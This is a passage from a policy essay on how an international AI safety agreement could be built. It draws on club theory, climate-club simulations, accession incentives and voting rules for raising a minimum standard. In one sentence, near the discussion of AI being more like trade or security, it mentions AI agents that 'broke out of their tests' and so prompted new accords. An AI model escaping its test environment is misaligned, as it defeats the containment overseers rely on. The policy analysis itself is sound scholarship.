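The EU deals with this by treating the threshold as a first filter. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California adds a revenue test, so that its heaviest duties fall on large companies. An international standard could use compute to decide which models regulators must examine, and use the results to decide which duties apply. This would rely more on the judgement of national regulators and give members more to disagree about.

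### The dilemma of the low floor

A minimum standard requires the largest changes from the states least willing to make them. Suppose three governments require 10, 30 and 60 days of outside testing before a developer releases a frontier model. All three could sign a 10-day minimum immediately because it would change nothing. With a 30-day minimum, only the government with the weakest rule would have to change its law, and it has the least desire to do so. A 60-day minimum would require large changes in two countries, but both governments have chosen not to require that much testing.

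A minimum based on what the five texts share would be close to the 10-day rule. The American companies have already promised internal controls and outside auditors, and European law goes further. If the founders added duties to report incidents to public authorities and protect model weights, the EU would have to change little. The United States would need new federal law, and if it rejected the standard, the developers who matter most would not be covered.

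The Paris Call illustrates both sides of the dilemma. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It contains no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which a developer must stop. If two companies got the same alarming test result, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either breaking a promise. Even with these modest terms, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Their absence may have had little to do with the content, since governments also refuse agreements because of who proposed them. Still, it suggests that founders can't count on a weaker text to attract participants.

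A low minimum would still have some value if it were law. If the Accord's promises became legal duties, a company could not drop them when a competitor pulled ahead. Basic rules would also be a real change for a state like Norland, which started with no AI law.

The minimum could become the most that any member requires. Members would be free to go further, but companies could tell each parliament that they already met the international standard and that stricter rules would only help foreign rivals. A government under that pressure might weaken its existing law, and the agreement would then have made things worse.

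### Raising the floor later

Supporters of starting with a low standard can reply that members could raise it once the institutions exist and regulators have some experience. This is plausible, but the original agreement has to provide for later increases. Otherwise each increase requires a new treaty negotiation, and the least willing member has as much power to block it as it had at the start.

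Treaties often put technical details in annexes. In an AI agreement, the main text would contain the lasting duties, such as requiring developers above a compute threshold to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. The annex would contain the threshold, the required tests and the reporting deadlines, which members could then update without ratifying a new treaty. Civil aviation has worked this way since the Chicago Convention, whose annexes hold the detailed safety standards. ICAO's governing council can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote.

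Aviation also allows exceptions that the founders of an AI agreement might want to narrow. A state that cannot follow an ICAO standard can notify the organization of the difference and remain a member. Governments can adopt strict standards more easily because they know they can depart from them. In an AI certification scheme, however, a state could use such an exception to avoid testing its most capable models and still keep its access to chips and markets, which would leave the main risk in place. The founders would have to decide which parts of an annex a state could decline without losing its certificate.

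A review clause would set dates for reconsidering the annexes, probably every year or two because AI changes quickly. Requiring members only to meet would not be enough, because if they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place and become less useful each year. The annex could instead expire on a fixed date. Reluctant members would then have a reason to negotiate, since no state could renew its certificate without a new annex. However, a deadlock would leave the scheme without a standard.

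The voting rule for raising the standard matters as much as the timetable. If increases require unanimity, any member can block them. If they require only a majority, some governments may choose not to join for fear of being bound by rules they oppose, which may make the standard harder to launch.

Updates to the annex also have to take effect in national law. A member's legislation could refer to the annex "as amended", so that new thresholds would apply automatically, but some constitutions limit how far a parliament can delegate its lawmaking power. The EU has a similar arrangement internally, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of Parliament.

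The White House Accord has none of these mechanisms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the Accord is voluntary, so any company can decline to follow a stricter standard.

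## When does it pay an outside state to join?

Norland, the hypothetical country that regulated its AI developer to win back its export markets, had no alternative. Most governments would have some alternatives, and some would object to the standard far more strongly than Norland did. Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, mainly in pollution and trade. Their work explains why founders who want a large membership have to withhold some benefit from outsiders, and when withholding it is likely to be enough to make them join.

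### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

No world authority can force a state to keep its promises, so an agreement lasts only while each member prefers staying to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two mathematical models to analyse environmental treaties under this condition. In the first, the membership, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the second, states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they would not want to renegotiate when the time came. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little better than no cooperation at all.

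Suppose the ten houses on the flooding river have no swimming pool to offer. Each contribution of 1,000 euros prevents 300 euros of damage at every house. Three households have no reason to form a group, because each contribution would save them only 900 euros together. Four households do, because each contribution would save them 1,200 euros. Once four contribute, none of them wants to leave, because the other three would then stop contributing.

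A fifth household gains more by staying out. If it joins, it avoids 1,500 euros of damage and pays 1,000, for a gain of 500. If it stays out, the other four still protect it from 1,200 euros of damage, and it pays nothing. So the group stops at four, even though every household would gain 2,000 euros if all ten contributed.

Suppose the embankment works twice as well, so that each contribution prevents 600 euros of damage at every house. Two households are now enough to make building worthwhile, and a third can leave it to them. The stable group shrinks from four to two, while the gain from full cooperation rises from 2,000 to 5,000 euros per household. In this example, voluntary cooperation falls further short of full cooperation when full cooperation is worth more.

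In a simple model with identical countries, *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that stable coalitions had only two or three members, however many countries there were. Nordhaus called this the "small coalition paradox". Ten countries, for example, would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

The underlying problem is how little of the benefit each state receives from its own efforts. In Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone sets its carbon price according to a simple rule:

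national carbon price = the country's share of world output × worldwide damage per ton

A country with a tenth of world output counts only a tenth of the damage its carbon emissions cause. Carbon prices average about 12 percent of the efficient level across countries of realistic sizes. By the same logic, a government whose country would suffer a tenth of the harm from a global AI accident has reason to regulate as if the accident were a tenth as bad.

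### What changes when members can exclude others

The embankment group stopped growing at four members because outsiders got the same protection as members. Only contributors get keys to the pool, so contributing is worthwhile no matter how many neighbours have already joined, provided that the members actually keep the gate locked.

*An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) also uses the example of a swimming pool to ask how many people should share a good of this kind. Each new member lowers the others' dues but makes the pool more crowded. The group is the best size when the saving from one more member equals the harm from the extra crowding. For a pair of shoes, the best group is normally one person. A pure public good never gets crowded, so a larger group is always better.

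The founders of an AI agreement could offer benefits that work best with different numbers of members. A common market for AI products becomes more attractive with each new member, because each one brings customers. But as long as factories cannot fill every order for advanced chips, a new member that buys them leaves fewer for the rest. A founding group that relied mainly on chips might therefore stop wanting new members before the agreement covered all the developers it was worried about.

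### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus set out four conditions for a successful club. Members must have something to share, each must gain even after paying its dues, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and none should want to leave. His proposed climate club would meet these conditions with two rules. Members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

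To test the idea, Nordhaus built a model of 15 countries and regions that trade with one another, suffer from climate change and pay to cut emissions. Each joins only if it benefits. For each of 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, he used a computer to search for a stable membership, meaning one where no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

One calculation is for the United States, assuming that the other high-income countries are already members and the target price is 25 dollars per ton. Its figures are in billions of dollars a year.

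| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on outsiders, the United States does best by letting others cut emissions. With the tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in lost trade benefits, while joining brings in $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

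In Nordhaus's full simulations, too, no region joined without a tariff on non-members. When he started with the original Kyoto members and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. But at target carbon prices of 12.5 and 25 dollars a ton, tariffs of 2 or 3 percent were enough to bring in every region. At 50 dollars, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains.

The climate club failed when its target carbon price was 100 dollars. Even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price ended up lower than with a 50-dollar target. Raising the target from 50 to 100 dollars doubles the required emission cut, from 36 to 72 percent, and roughly quadruples its cost, but the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before, so most regions chose to pay it rather than join. The founders of an AI agreement would face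 the same limit if they made the standard much stricter without having more benefits to withhold from states that stay out.

Nordhaus's results depend heavily on members profiting from the tariff they impose. When a large market taxes imports, foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax. If the tariff is not too high, the importing country gains overall. Refusing to sell chips brings no such gain, because the seller loses the sale. In Nordhaus's example of the United States, 70 percent of the tariff's effect on the decision to join comes from collecting tariffs and 30 percent from avoiding them. Without the gains from collecting tariffs, the United States would still gain from joining, but by 7.4 billion dollars a year instead of 44.1 billion.

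The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to prohibit retaliation, but excluded states would have little reason to accept this. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the world trading system, and recommends doing so only if the benefits justify that risk.

The breadth of the tariff also matters. Nordhaus found that a narrower penalty, a duty based on the carbon content of each import, did little to increase membership. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on electricity from coal would hardly affect the country. The restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed are also narrow, covering only AI products and inputs. They would put strong pressure on a state with large AI ambitions but very little on one that mainly exports coffee. That may be acceptable, because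 the coffee exporter is also less likely to build a dangerous model.

Nordhaus did not settle whether such a club should begin with a large conference or with a few countries that design the rules and invite others. The simulations show which groups of members would last, but reveal little about how to form them.

### How membership can spread

In 1993 the economist Richard Baldwin proposed a "domino theory" to explain the spread of free trade agreements. When two countries remove tariffs between them, exporters in a third country lose sales to competitors inside the agreement, so they lobby their own government harder for access. If the government joins, the free trade area grows, and exporters in the remaining countries lose even more sales. The companies in Norland lobbied in the same way when they asked their government to seek certification.

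Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested the theory with an index of how strongly each agreement should affect each outside country. They found that agreements were contagious, and the result held across different samples and statistical methods. The test matters because other events could have caused agreements to spread at the same time, including the break-up of the Soviet Union, the spread of democracy and simple imitation (VoxEU, *Contagious FTAs*).

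However, the outsiders in this research respond by signing new trade agreements, not necessarily by joining the original one. An excluded state can make up some of its losses by forming an agreement with other excluded states. Evidence of contagion among trade agreements is therefore weaker support for the idea that a single AI agreement would keep gaining members. Pressure from the founding group might instead lead outsiders to form a second group with looser rules.

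Political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999) that states can join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than before. If a few states can benefit from an arrangement without the others, they can set it up and so remove the situation that the others preferred. Gruber called this "go-it-alone power". The others must then choose between joining and being left behind, and joining may be the better choice even if both are worse than what they had.

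Gruber's main example is the North American Free Trade Agreement. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber 1999) argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely" disliked the agreement, but joined without anyone bullying them because they feared what would happen if their neighbours went ahead alone. It is hard to know what governments privately wanted, and leaders who accept an unpopular treaty have reasons to exaggerate their reluctance. But Gruber's logic holds whatever Mexico and Canada really thought, and it closely fits the AI proposal, in which the founders would end unrestricted trade in chips and models and then offer it back on conditions.

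Nordhaus's simulations are more encouraging. Every region preferred a club with modest carbon prices to no club, including regions that stayed out and paid the tariff, because they gained more from other countries' emission cuts than they lost in trade. Across all the combinations with a tariff, regions were worse off in only 12 percent of cases. These results differ from Gruber's account mostly because of how much outsiders value the public good. A government that fears a global AI accident could welcome an agreement even if it resents having to join, whereas one that considers the danger exaggerated would see only the loss of access.

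### A worked example

These results fit into one condition. A state joins if

c ≤ V × M − R

Here *c* is the state's net cost of compliance, after subtracting any gains from regulating its own developers. *V* is the value of access to the whole world AI economy, and *M* is the share of that economy held by existing members. *R* is the outside option, meaning what the state could still get from a rival supplier or another market if it stayed out.

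The following numbers are invented. The founders hold half of the world's AI economy, and five outsiders hold a tenth each. Full access is worth 6 to each outsider, and no rival offers an alternative, so R is 0. The outsiders decide one at a time, starting with the one with the lowest cost.

| Outsider | Cost of compliance (c) | Share already inside (M) | Value of access (V × M) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
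| A | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Joins |
| B | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Joins |
| C | 4 | 0.7 | 4.2 | Joins |
| D | 4.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | Joins |
| E | 7 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Stays out |

At the start, only A would gain by joining. B, C and D join because others joined before them. E would stay out even if every other state were a member, because joining would cost it more than full access is worth.

D also illustrates Gruber's argument. Before the agreement, it could trade with the same members without having any AI law, and that access was worth 4.8. Now it has to give up 4.6 to keep that access. Joining is still better than losing the full 4.8, but the agreement leaves D better off than before only if the additional safety is worth more than 4.6 to it.

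#### Critical mass

Suppose a founder that holds 0.2 of the AI economy refuses to take part. The remaining founders hold only 0.3, so access to their markets is worth 1.8. That is too little to bring in even A, so the agreement never grows, although the outsiders are as willing to comply as before.

The remaining founders could try to make access more valuable, for instance by sharing better models. If this raises V from 6 to 8, access is worth 2.4 to A, and A joins. The members then hold 0.4, which makes access worth 3.2 to B. This is less than B's cost of 3.5, so B stays out and no more states join after A.

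The agreement lacks *critical mass*, the membership beyond which each new member makes joining worthwhile for the next. With V at 6, B is the obstacle, since it joins only when members hold at least 0.583 of the AI economy. A adds 0.1, so the founders must start with just over 0.48 for B to join. They gain one member if they start with 0.48 and four if they start with 0.49. Real states would not respond so precisely, but an agreement whose founders fell slightly short could still end up much smaller than expected.

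One way the growth that stalled at one state could restart is for B, C and D to agree to join together. For each of them, the other members would then hold 0.6 of the AI economy. That makes access worth 4.8, which is more than any of them pays to comply, so none would want to leave. An agreement that took effect only after a set number of states had ratified it could help them coordinate, because B would not have to bear the costs before C and D had joined.

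The founders could also reduce B's costs, perhaps by helping it set up a regulator. Reducing them from 3.5 to 3.2 would persuade B to join, and C and D would follow. The founders would therefore do better to concentrate their help on the state holding up the others than to spread it evenly.

But paying states to join can cause problems, and Nordhaus left such payments out of the model. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating, split it equally, and can change the split by majority vote. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. Technical help for a regulator is probably safer than cash, because it is harder to redistribute.

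#### A rival supplier

Suppose the founders are again the original group, which holds 0.5, but a rival now offers every outsider an alternative worth 1.5, such as cheaper chips without conditions. Joining still gives A access worth 3, but A would lose the rival's offer, so it would gain only 1.5 before compliance costs. Those costs are 2, so A stays out, as do the other four.

To win the first four states back, the founders would have to raise V from 6 to about 8.4. The rival can prevent the agreement from growing by offering only half of what A would gain from access to the founders' markets. One of the most important questions for the proposal is therefore how good an alternative China or another supplier could offer in practice.

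#### When members leave

The same condition determines whether members stay. Suppose A, B, C and D have joined the original founders, and then the founder with 0.2 of the AI economy leaves. The other members now hold only 0.6 of the AI economy, so membership is worth 3.6 to D but costs it 4.6, and D leaves. Membership is then worth only 3 to C, which also leaves, followed by B and A. The outcome is as bad as if the founder had never joined, although it takes longer to appear.

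States that joined only for access would leave if a rival made a better offer. States that had come to value the rules themselves would be less likely to leave, but the founders could not easily tell the two groups apart while the benefits lasted.

### Would the founders carry out the threat?

The example assumes that founders always exclude states that refuse to join. But exclusion also reduces the founders' own sales and may lose them the goodwill of allies. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may not be credible or legitimate. An outside state that expects the founders to give in has less reason to join, because it expects to keep its market access without regulating anything.

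This doubt can be added to the condition. Let *p* be the probability that the founders carry out the threat. If they do, the state that stays out gets R. If they don't, it keeps access worth V × M without paying to comply. It therefore joins only if

c ≤ p × (V × M − R)

In the original example, A joins only if it thinks the chance of exclusion is at least two-thirds. B needs to be about 97 percent sure. If all five outsiders put the chance at 90 percent, A joins and the rest stay out. The margins in the example are deliberately thin, and a state with low costs or a lot to lose from exclusion would join despite more doubt. Still, the founders can lose most of their potential members even if no one thinks the threat of exclusion is an outright bluff.

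The founders' threat to exclude outsiders is probably least believable at the beginning, when they hold half of the AI economy and would be cutting themselves off from the other half. After four states have joined, they only have to exclude E, which holds a tenth. Members therefore lose less by carrying out the threat as more states join, but by then they also need it less. The automatic enforcement clause that Trager and colleagues proposed would make the early threat more believable, since members would have to change their laws to avoid excluding a state. But founders who doubted their own resolve might refuse to adopt the clause.

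*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that asks others to contribute to a public good. The leading state can threaten to stop contributing if another state free-rides. The larger the leading state is, the less credible this threat becomes, because a larger state would lose more of the benefit that it provides for itself. For example, other states would not expect the United States to drop its own AI safety rules because Norland had none.

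The leading state can also pay a fixed cost to exclude free riders from the benefits. In the model, every state then contributes, because outsiders get nothing. Stone and colleagues found that, for any given cost of exclusion, leading states above a certain size prefer to exclude. This seems to favour an American-led agreement based on access, although the model assumes that exclusion removes every benefit of cooperation, and states outside an AI agreement would still benefit from the lower risk of an accident.

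Excluding other states harms the founders more when they face a rival. Stone and colleagues use this to explain why the United States built open economic institutions after 1945, even though it was strong enough to demand better terms from each country separately. It needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, so excluding them would have damaged its own security. Today, the US government might hesitate to deny chips to a partner that could turn to China. A Chinese alternative would therefore weaken the agreement both by giving states a better option if they stay out and by making the founders less willing to exclude them.

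Founders can make a threat more believable by accepting some of the losses early. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped grain sales that its own farmers depended on, and it had some success in organising wider sanctions. After the repression of the Solidarity movement in Poland in 1981, it was less willing to accept such losses. It threatened the European subsidiaries of American companies that traded with the Soviet Union, but backed down when European governments defied it. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that outsiders would pay attention to whether the founders had already turned down profitable sales. Founders that kept granting exceptions to their largest customers would have trouble convincing other states that their threats were serious.

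### Joining for the sake of safety

The examples so far treat compliance mainly as a burden that states accept in return for access. Some states would regulate anyway to protect their own residents. Joining may add almost no net burden for them, or even leave them better off, so they would need no threat. Buchanan noted that the theory of clubs applies only to people who join for economic reasons, not to those who join for companionship. Governments may likewise join an AI agreement because they trust the founders, want a say in its rules or don't want to look irresponsible.

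A serious accident could also reduce the net cost for many states at once. If the founders held only 0.3 and V was 6, nobody in the example would join. But if an accident convinced each outsider that regulating its own developers was worth 2 more than it had thought, the costs would fall to 0, 1.5, 2, 2.6 and 5. A, B, C and D would then join in turn, even though the founders could withhold no more than before. Governments' attention to a danger often fades, so the change might not last, and some of the new members would then want to leave.

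Fear of an accident does not remove the incentive to free-ride. A small state may be very worried about AI and still conclude that its own law would make almost no difference to the worldwide risk. A large state with leading developers has more reason to act, because its rules reduce the risk by more and its own people get a larger share of the benefit. China is the clearest example, since it has more to gain than most countries from preventing an accident, including one caused by its own companies. However, threats of exclusion work less well on China than on most countries, because it has the best chance of finding or building alternatives to the founders' chips and models.

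## Does starting small produce a stronger agreement?

A state that joins an AI agreement to get chips also gets a vote on the standard, and may vote to weaken it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, studied how founders can avoid this. They argued that starting with far fewer members than the founders eventually want, as many organisations do, can be a sensible strategy. In this strategy, which they called *sequential construction*, founders start with the states that want the strictest rules and admit others as those states' preferences change.

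### Thirty-one states and one rule

In their model, all members follow the same rule and can change it only by a two-thirds majority. Suppose 31 states have to decide how many days of outside testing a frontier model needs before release. Any change then takes 21 votes. State 1 wants one day, state 2 wants two, and so on up to state 31.

If all 31 states join at the start, they begin with no rule and vote on adding one day at a time. An 11-day rule passes with 21 votes, from states 11 to 31. A 12-day rule fails because it gets only 20. The average member wants 16 days, but the eleven most reluctant states can block anything above 11.

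Now suppose only states 25 to 31, the seven strictest, found the agreement. Raising the rule takes five votes, so they reach 27 days. Every year after that, each state wants one more day of testing than it did the year before, and the founders admit a state once it wants at least 25 days. After ten years this agreement has 17 members and a 30-day rule, compared with 31 members and a 21-day rule for the agreement that was open to everyone.

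If the 17 members admit the other 14 all at once, the rule stays at 30 days. Nineteen states want to loosen it, but that takes 21 votes. The rule is nine days longer than in the open agreement only because the states joined in a different order. The members, their preferences and the voting rule are the same. Requiring a two-thirds majority makes any existing rule hard to change, whether it is the weak rule of an agreement that started large or the strict rule of one that started small.

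The reluctant states might refuse to join on these terms. State 1 wants 11 days by then but would have to accept 30, so the founders would need to withhold something it valued to get it to join.

Admitting a state early is risky for the founders because a new member gets a vote as well as contributing its own cooperation. If the founders admitted state 10 in the first year, expecting it to become stricter, it would have a vote while it still wanted a 10-day rule. They can avoid that risk by waiting.

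An agreement can require states to change before they join, or it can admit them early because membership itself may change them. *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* (Kelley, 2010) compares "clubs," which take the first approach, with "convoys," which admit the whole region and try to influence states from inside. It concludes that the tools available before admission generally have the advantage, though this varies by issue.

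### Which voting rule protects the standard

The result depends on the size of the majority. The table shows the testing rule after ten years under three voting rules.

| Votes needed to change the rule | Open to all from the start | 17 members, admitted in stages | After the other 14 join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 days | 33 days | 26 days |
| Two-thirds | 21 days | 30 days | 30 days |
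| Unanimity | 11 days | 25 days | 25 days |

With a simple majority, the 17 members set the strictest standard, but they lose their advantage as soon as everyone else joins. Unanimity prevents new members from weakening the standard, but the standard starts lower because the least strict member sets it. In this example, founders who want both a strict standard and a large membership do best with a two-thirds majority. They could do better by requiring a large majority to loosen the standard and a smaller one to tighten it, although reluctant states would then have more reason to stay out.

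A technical annex that expired on a fixed date would remove this protection. All 31 states would then be negotiating without an existing rule to fall back on, as they would have at the start, and could settle for 21 days. The founders could avoid this by keeping the old annex in force until two-thirds of the members agree on a new one, but then the reluctant members would have less reason to negotiate.

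The history of trade rules suggests that a standard can also weaken without anyone voting to loosen it. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much the GATT and the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased trade between their members as membership grew. The GATT increased trade by about 20 percent when it had ten members, but had no detectable effect at around 60. The WTO increased trade by almost 50 percent in 1995, when it had 98 members, but had no detectable effect ten years later, when it had about 148.

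Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Governments that could no longer use tariffs turned to other trade barriers, and each new member was another state that could block a ban on them. An AI agreement could become ineffective in the same way if a single member could stop the others from lowering an outdated compute threshold.

The evidence is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. When Bearce and Eldredge used a different statistical method, which includes pairs of countries with little or no trade, they found that the GATT had no effect at any size. They kept their overall conclusion in the published version.

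An organisation that requires consensus may also lose its most powerful member. Goldstein and Sykes argue that American support for the WTO eroded partly because it decides by consensus and negotiates everything as a single package. In 1992 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe made a limited exception to consensus, called "consensus minus one", which let the other members act against a state that had grossly violated its commitments. They used it to suspend Yugoslavia that year. An AI agreement would need at least this exception, since otherwise a member could veto the withdrawal of its own certificate.

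### Organisations that started small

Kelley's review of regional organisations gives some support to starting small. Some that did so became deeply integrated, above all the European Union, which began with six states. No large regional organisation that included everyone from the start had integrated as deeply. But the Andean Community and many African groupings also started small and achieved little. Kelley suspects that large groups struggle mainly because their members differ more, rather than because of their size.

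Even the successful cases do not prove that starting small makes an agreement deep. A deep agreement imposes strict obligations, which put off reluctant states, so it will tend to start small whatever its founders intended. The problem may also have been easy to solve. If industry has a cheap substitute for a pollutant, a few governments can agree on strict limits and the rest can follow once the substitute is on sale. The substitute, rather than the order in which states joined, would then explain the agreement's depth.

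### Does a broad agreement have to be shallow?

The case for starting small assumes a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement with more members requires less of each. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this trade-off appears only when every member must follow the same policy. If states can accept different obligations, a reluctant member can make a smaller change without anyone else having to do less. Gilligan uses this to explain why the founders of some major post-war organisations did not keep reluctant states out. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies. The GATT admitted India in 1948, although it was one of the most protectionist countries.

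In one of Gilligan's examples, four states each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. If all five make an agreement, the total falls to about 2.2. If the heavy polluter is left out, it falls only to about 3.5, partly because the heavy polluter makes no cut and partly because the other four cut less, together emitting 1.47 units instead of 0.84. The heavy polluter cuts its emissions by only a third when it takes part, but the others value that cut enough to make larger cuts in return.

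Gilligan assumes that if any invited state refuses, no state starts cooperating until they have negotiated again. This prevents free riding. Without this assumption, as Gilligan acknowledges, the heavy polluter in the example would have reason to refuse, because it would be better off if the others went ahead without it. A state invited to join an AI agreement would have the same reason to refuse if it expected the founders to regulate their own developers anyway.

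Later studies give the trade-off limited support. In *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, Slapin and Gray (2014) used an expert survey and found no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. Larger organisations did have more ambitious goals, which may make their achievements look shallow by comparison. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off exists when a group of states makes its first trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements. If that applies to AI, the founders would gain most from keeping the first negotiation small.

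*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined how different kinds of depth affected the ratification of 211 environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations had 30 percent fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no detectable difference. Treaties that offered assistance to all members had 79 percent more ratifications, and those with procedures for settling disputes had 29 percent more.

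Bernauer and colleagues' findings do not show that the founders could add strict enforcement to an AI agreement without losing members. They could record only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they could not rule out that most were little more than nominal. Governments may have ignored these provisions because they did not expect anyone to use them. An automatic ban on AI trade would be much harder to ignore. The findings on assistance are more useful to the founders, because they suggest that help with setting up a regulator could offset some of the deterrent effect of specific duties.

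A minimum standard for AI falls between requiring every member to adopt an identical policy and letting policies vary freely. Members can require more than the minimum, so admitting a lax state would not force the EU to loosen its own law. But if the founders lower the minimum to admit one state, they also lower it for every other state that would do only what the agreement requires.

The founding states could give different states different duties. Thompson and Verdier describe a trade-off in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Offering every state the same deal gives some more incentive than they need, because compliance costs differ, but tailored deals require many more negotiations. A practical compromise would be to base duties on what each state has. For example, a country with no large data centres hardly needs a system for licensing them.

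Basing duties on what a government is willing to accept would be riskier for AI than for pollution. A pollution treaty still does some good if a heavy polluter cuts its emissions by only a third. But if a state with leading AI developers gets lenient terms, the most dangerous models may be under the weakest rules, and developers elsewhere have a reason to move there.

A narrow agreement can also achieve less in total. After ten years in the 31-state example, the staged agreement requires 30 days of testing in each of 17 states, a total of 510 days if every state counts equally. The open agreement requires 21 days in each of 31 states, a total of 651. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not, and finds that countries are better off with the broad ones. This applies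 most clearly to problems like carbon emissions, where every ton counts equally wherever it comes from. With AI, a strict rule in the two or three states with frontier developers may be worth more than a modest rule everywhere.

### Is AI more like trade or more like security?

Starting with a few states and admitting others later works only if reluctant states come to want stricter rules and the founders can roughly predict when. In trade and environmental policy, some forces push states in this direction. Growing trade creates companies that want open markets, and better information about environmental damage makes voters less willing to tolerate it. Security is less promising, since a new rivalry can turn a government against arms limits within months. A small agreement between friendly states also leaves out the rivals whose weapons made an agreement necessary.

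Governments' views on AI have changed in ways that are hard to predict. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that both leading AI powers supported multilateral rules only selectively and reluctantly, that Russia and Iran rejected them, and that many other states were indifferent. A year later, after AI agents had broken out of their tests, the White House and six companies signed an accord and nine governments signed the Paris Call. If accidents drive these changes, the founders cannot set a reliable timetable for admitting other states, and support may fade after a few years without an accident.

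Ten years would also be a long wait. While the members in the 31-state example were improving their rule, 14 states had no obligations. An environmental treaty can often make up for late joiners, but a single dangerous AI model from an outside state could cause harm before that state joined.

A more basic difficulty is that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with the states that want the strictest rules, while the AI proposal selects founders by what they control. Among the likely founders, the EU has the most detailed binding law, while the United States holds most of the chips. A group founded by the strictest states would have less to withhold from outsiders. The most powerful states could attract members, but nothing ensures that the rule they protect with a two-thirds vote would be strict. The two approaches would produce the same founding group only if the United States came to want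 strict rules.

Later members may not be admitted in order of how strict their regulations are, either. Davis (2025) reports in *Who Joins the Club?* that, across more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, geopolitical alignment predicted membership better than a state's economic policies did. Allies got in faster and on easier terms. Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club*, found that political ties also mattered more than the expected gains from trade cooperation in admission to the GATT and WTO. Japan and South Korea, for example, entered with help as Cold War allies, while China waited until 2001.

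An AI agreement that worked this way would give votes to friendly governments with weak rules and keep out rivals that met the standard. Davis also finds that organisations rarely expel anyone, so the founders would find it hard to correct such mistakes. Admission rules are often kept vague so that members can choose whom they like. Certification against published criteria would leave less room for favouritism if states that passed the audit became members without a further vote. But founders may not want to give up that vote. Allison Carnegie, in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, points out that leading states may be torn over whether to keep their rivals out for security reasons.

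Whether AI resembles trade or security depends on the part of the standard. Duties to test products for sale and report accidents are like other product safety rules. Companies that sell in many countries prefer to follow one set of rules, and a government that adopts them gives up little power over its rivals. These duties seem well suited to an agreement that grows in stages.

Limits on how capable a model may become, or a duty to reveal unannounced projects, are closer to arms control. A government that accepted them could fall behind a rival that did not, so it would want the rival bound from the start. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites proposals in which treaties between two states are considered more feasible in the short term than larger ones. A treaty between the United States and China would have even fewer members than a founding group of allies, but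 it would include the reluctant state from the start.

*Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows in a model that states can keep cooperating efficiently on trade under great-power rivalry if they negotiate over tariffs and leave domestic standards to each government. The founders of an AI agreement do not have this easier option, because the agreement's purpose is to change domestic standards. They could still build the testing and reporting rules in stages while negotiating separately with China over the most dangerous capabilities, though Beijing might be less willing to discuss those capabilities while those rules were cutting off its trade.

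## Can the rules of a large market spread without a treaty?

Rules can spread abroad without negotiation. China has used European laws as models for its own on chemicals and hazardous substances, and websites far from Europe show cookie consent notices, though no treaty required either. Bradford (2012) named this influence of EU law in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that the EU doesn't need other governments' cooperation to exert it. If the effect extends to AI, a founding group could reserve its inducements for rules that don't spread on their own.

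### Two routes abroad

A company that has to change its product for European customers may sell the changed version everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost more. Other governments can also copy the European rule into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the first detailed forecast of both kinds of spread for AI, based on the draft of the EU's AI Act.

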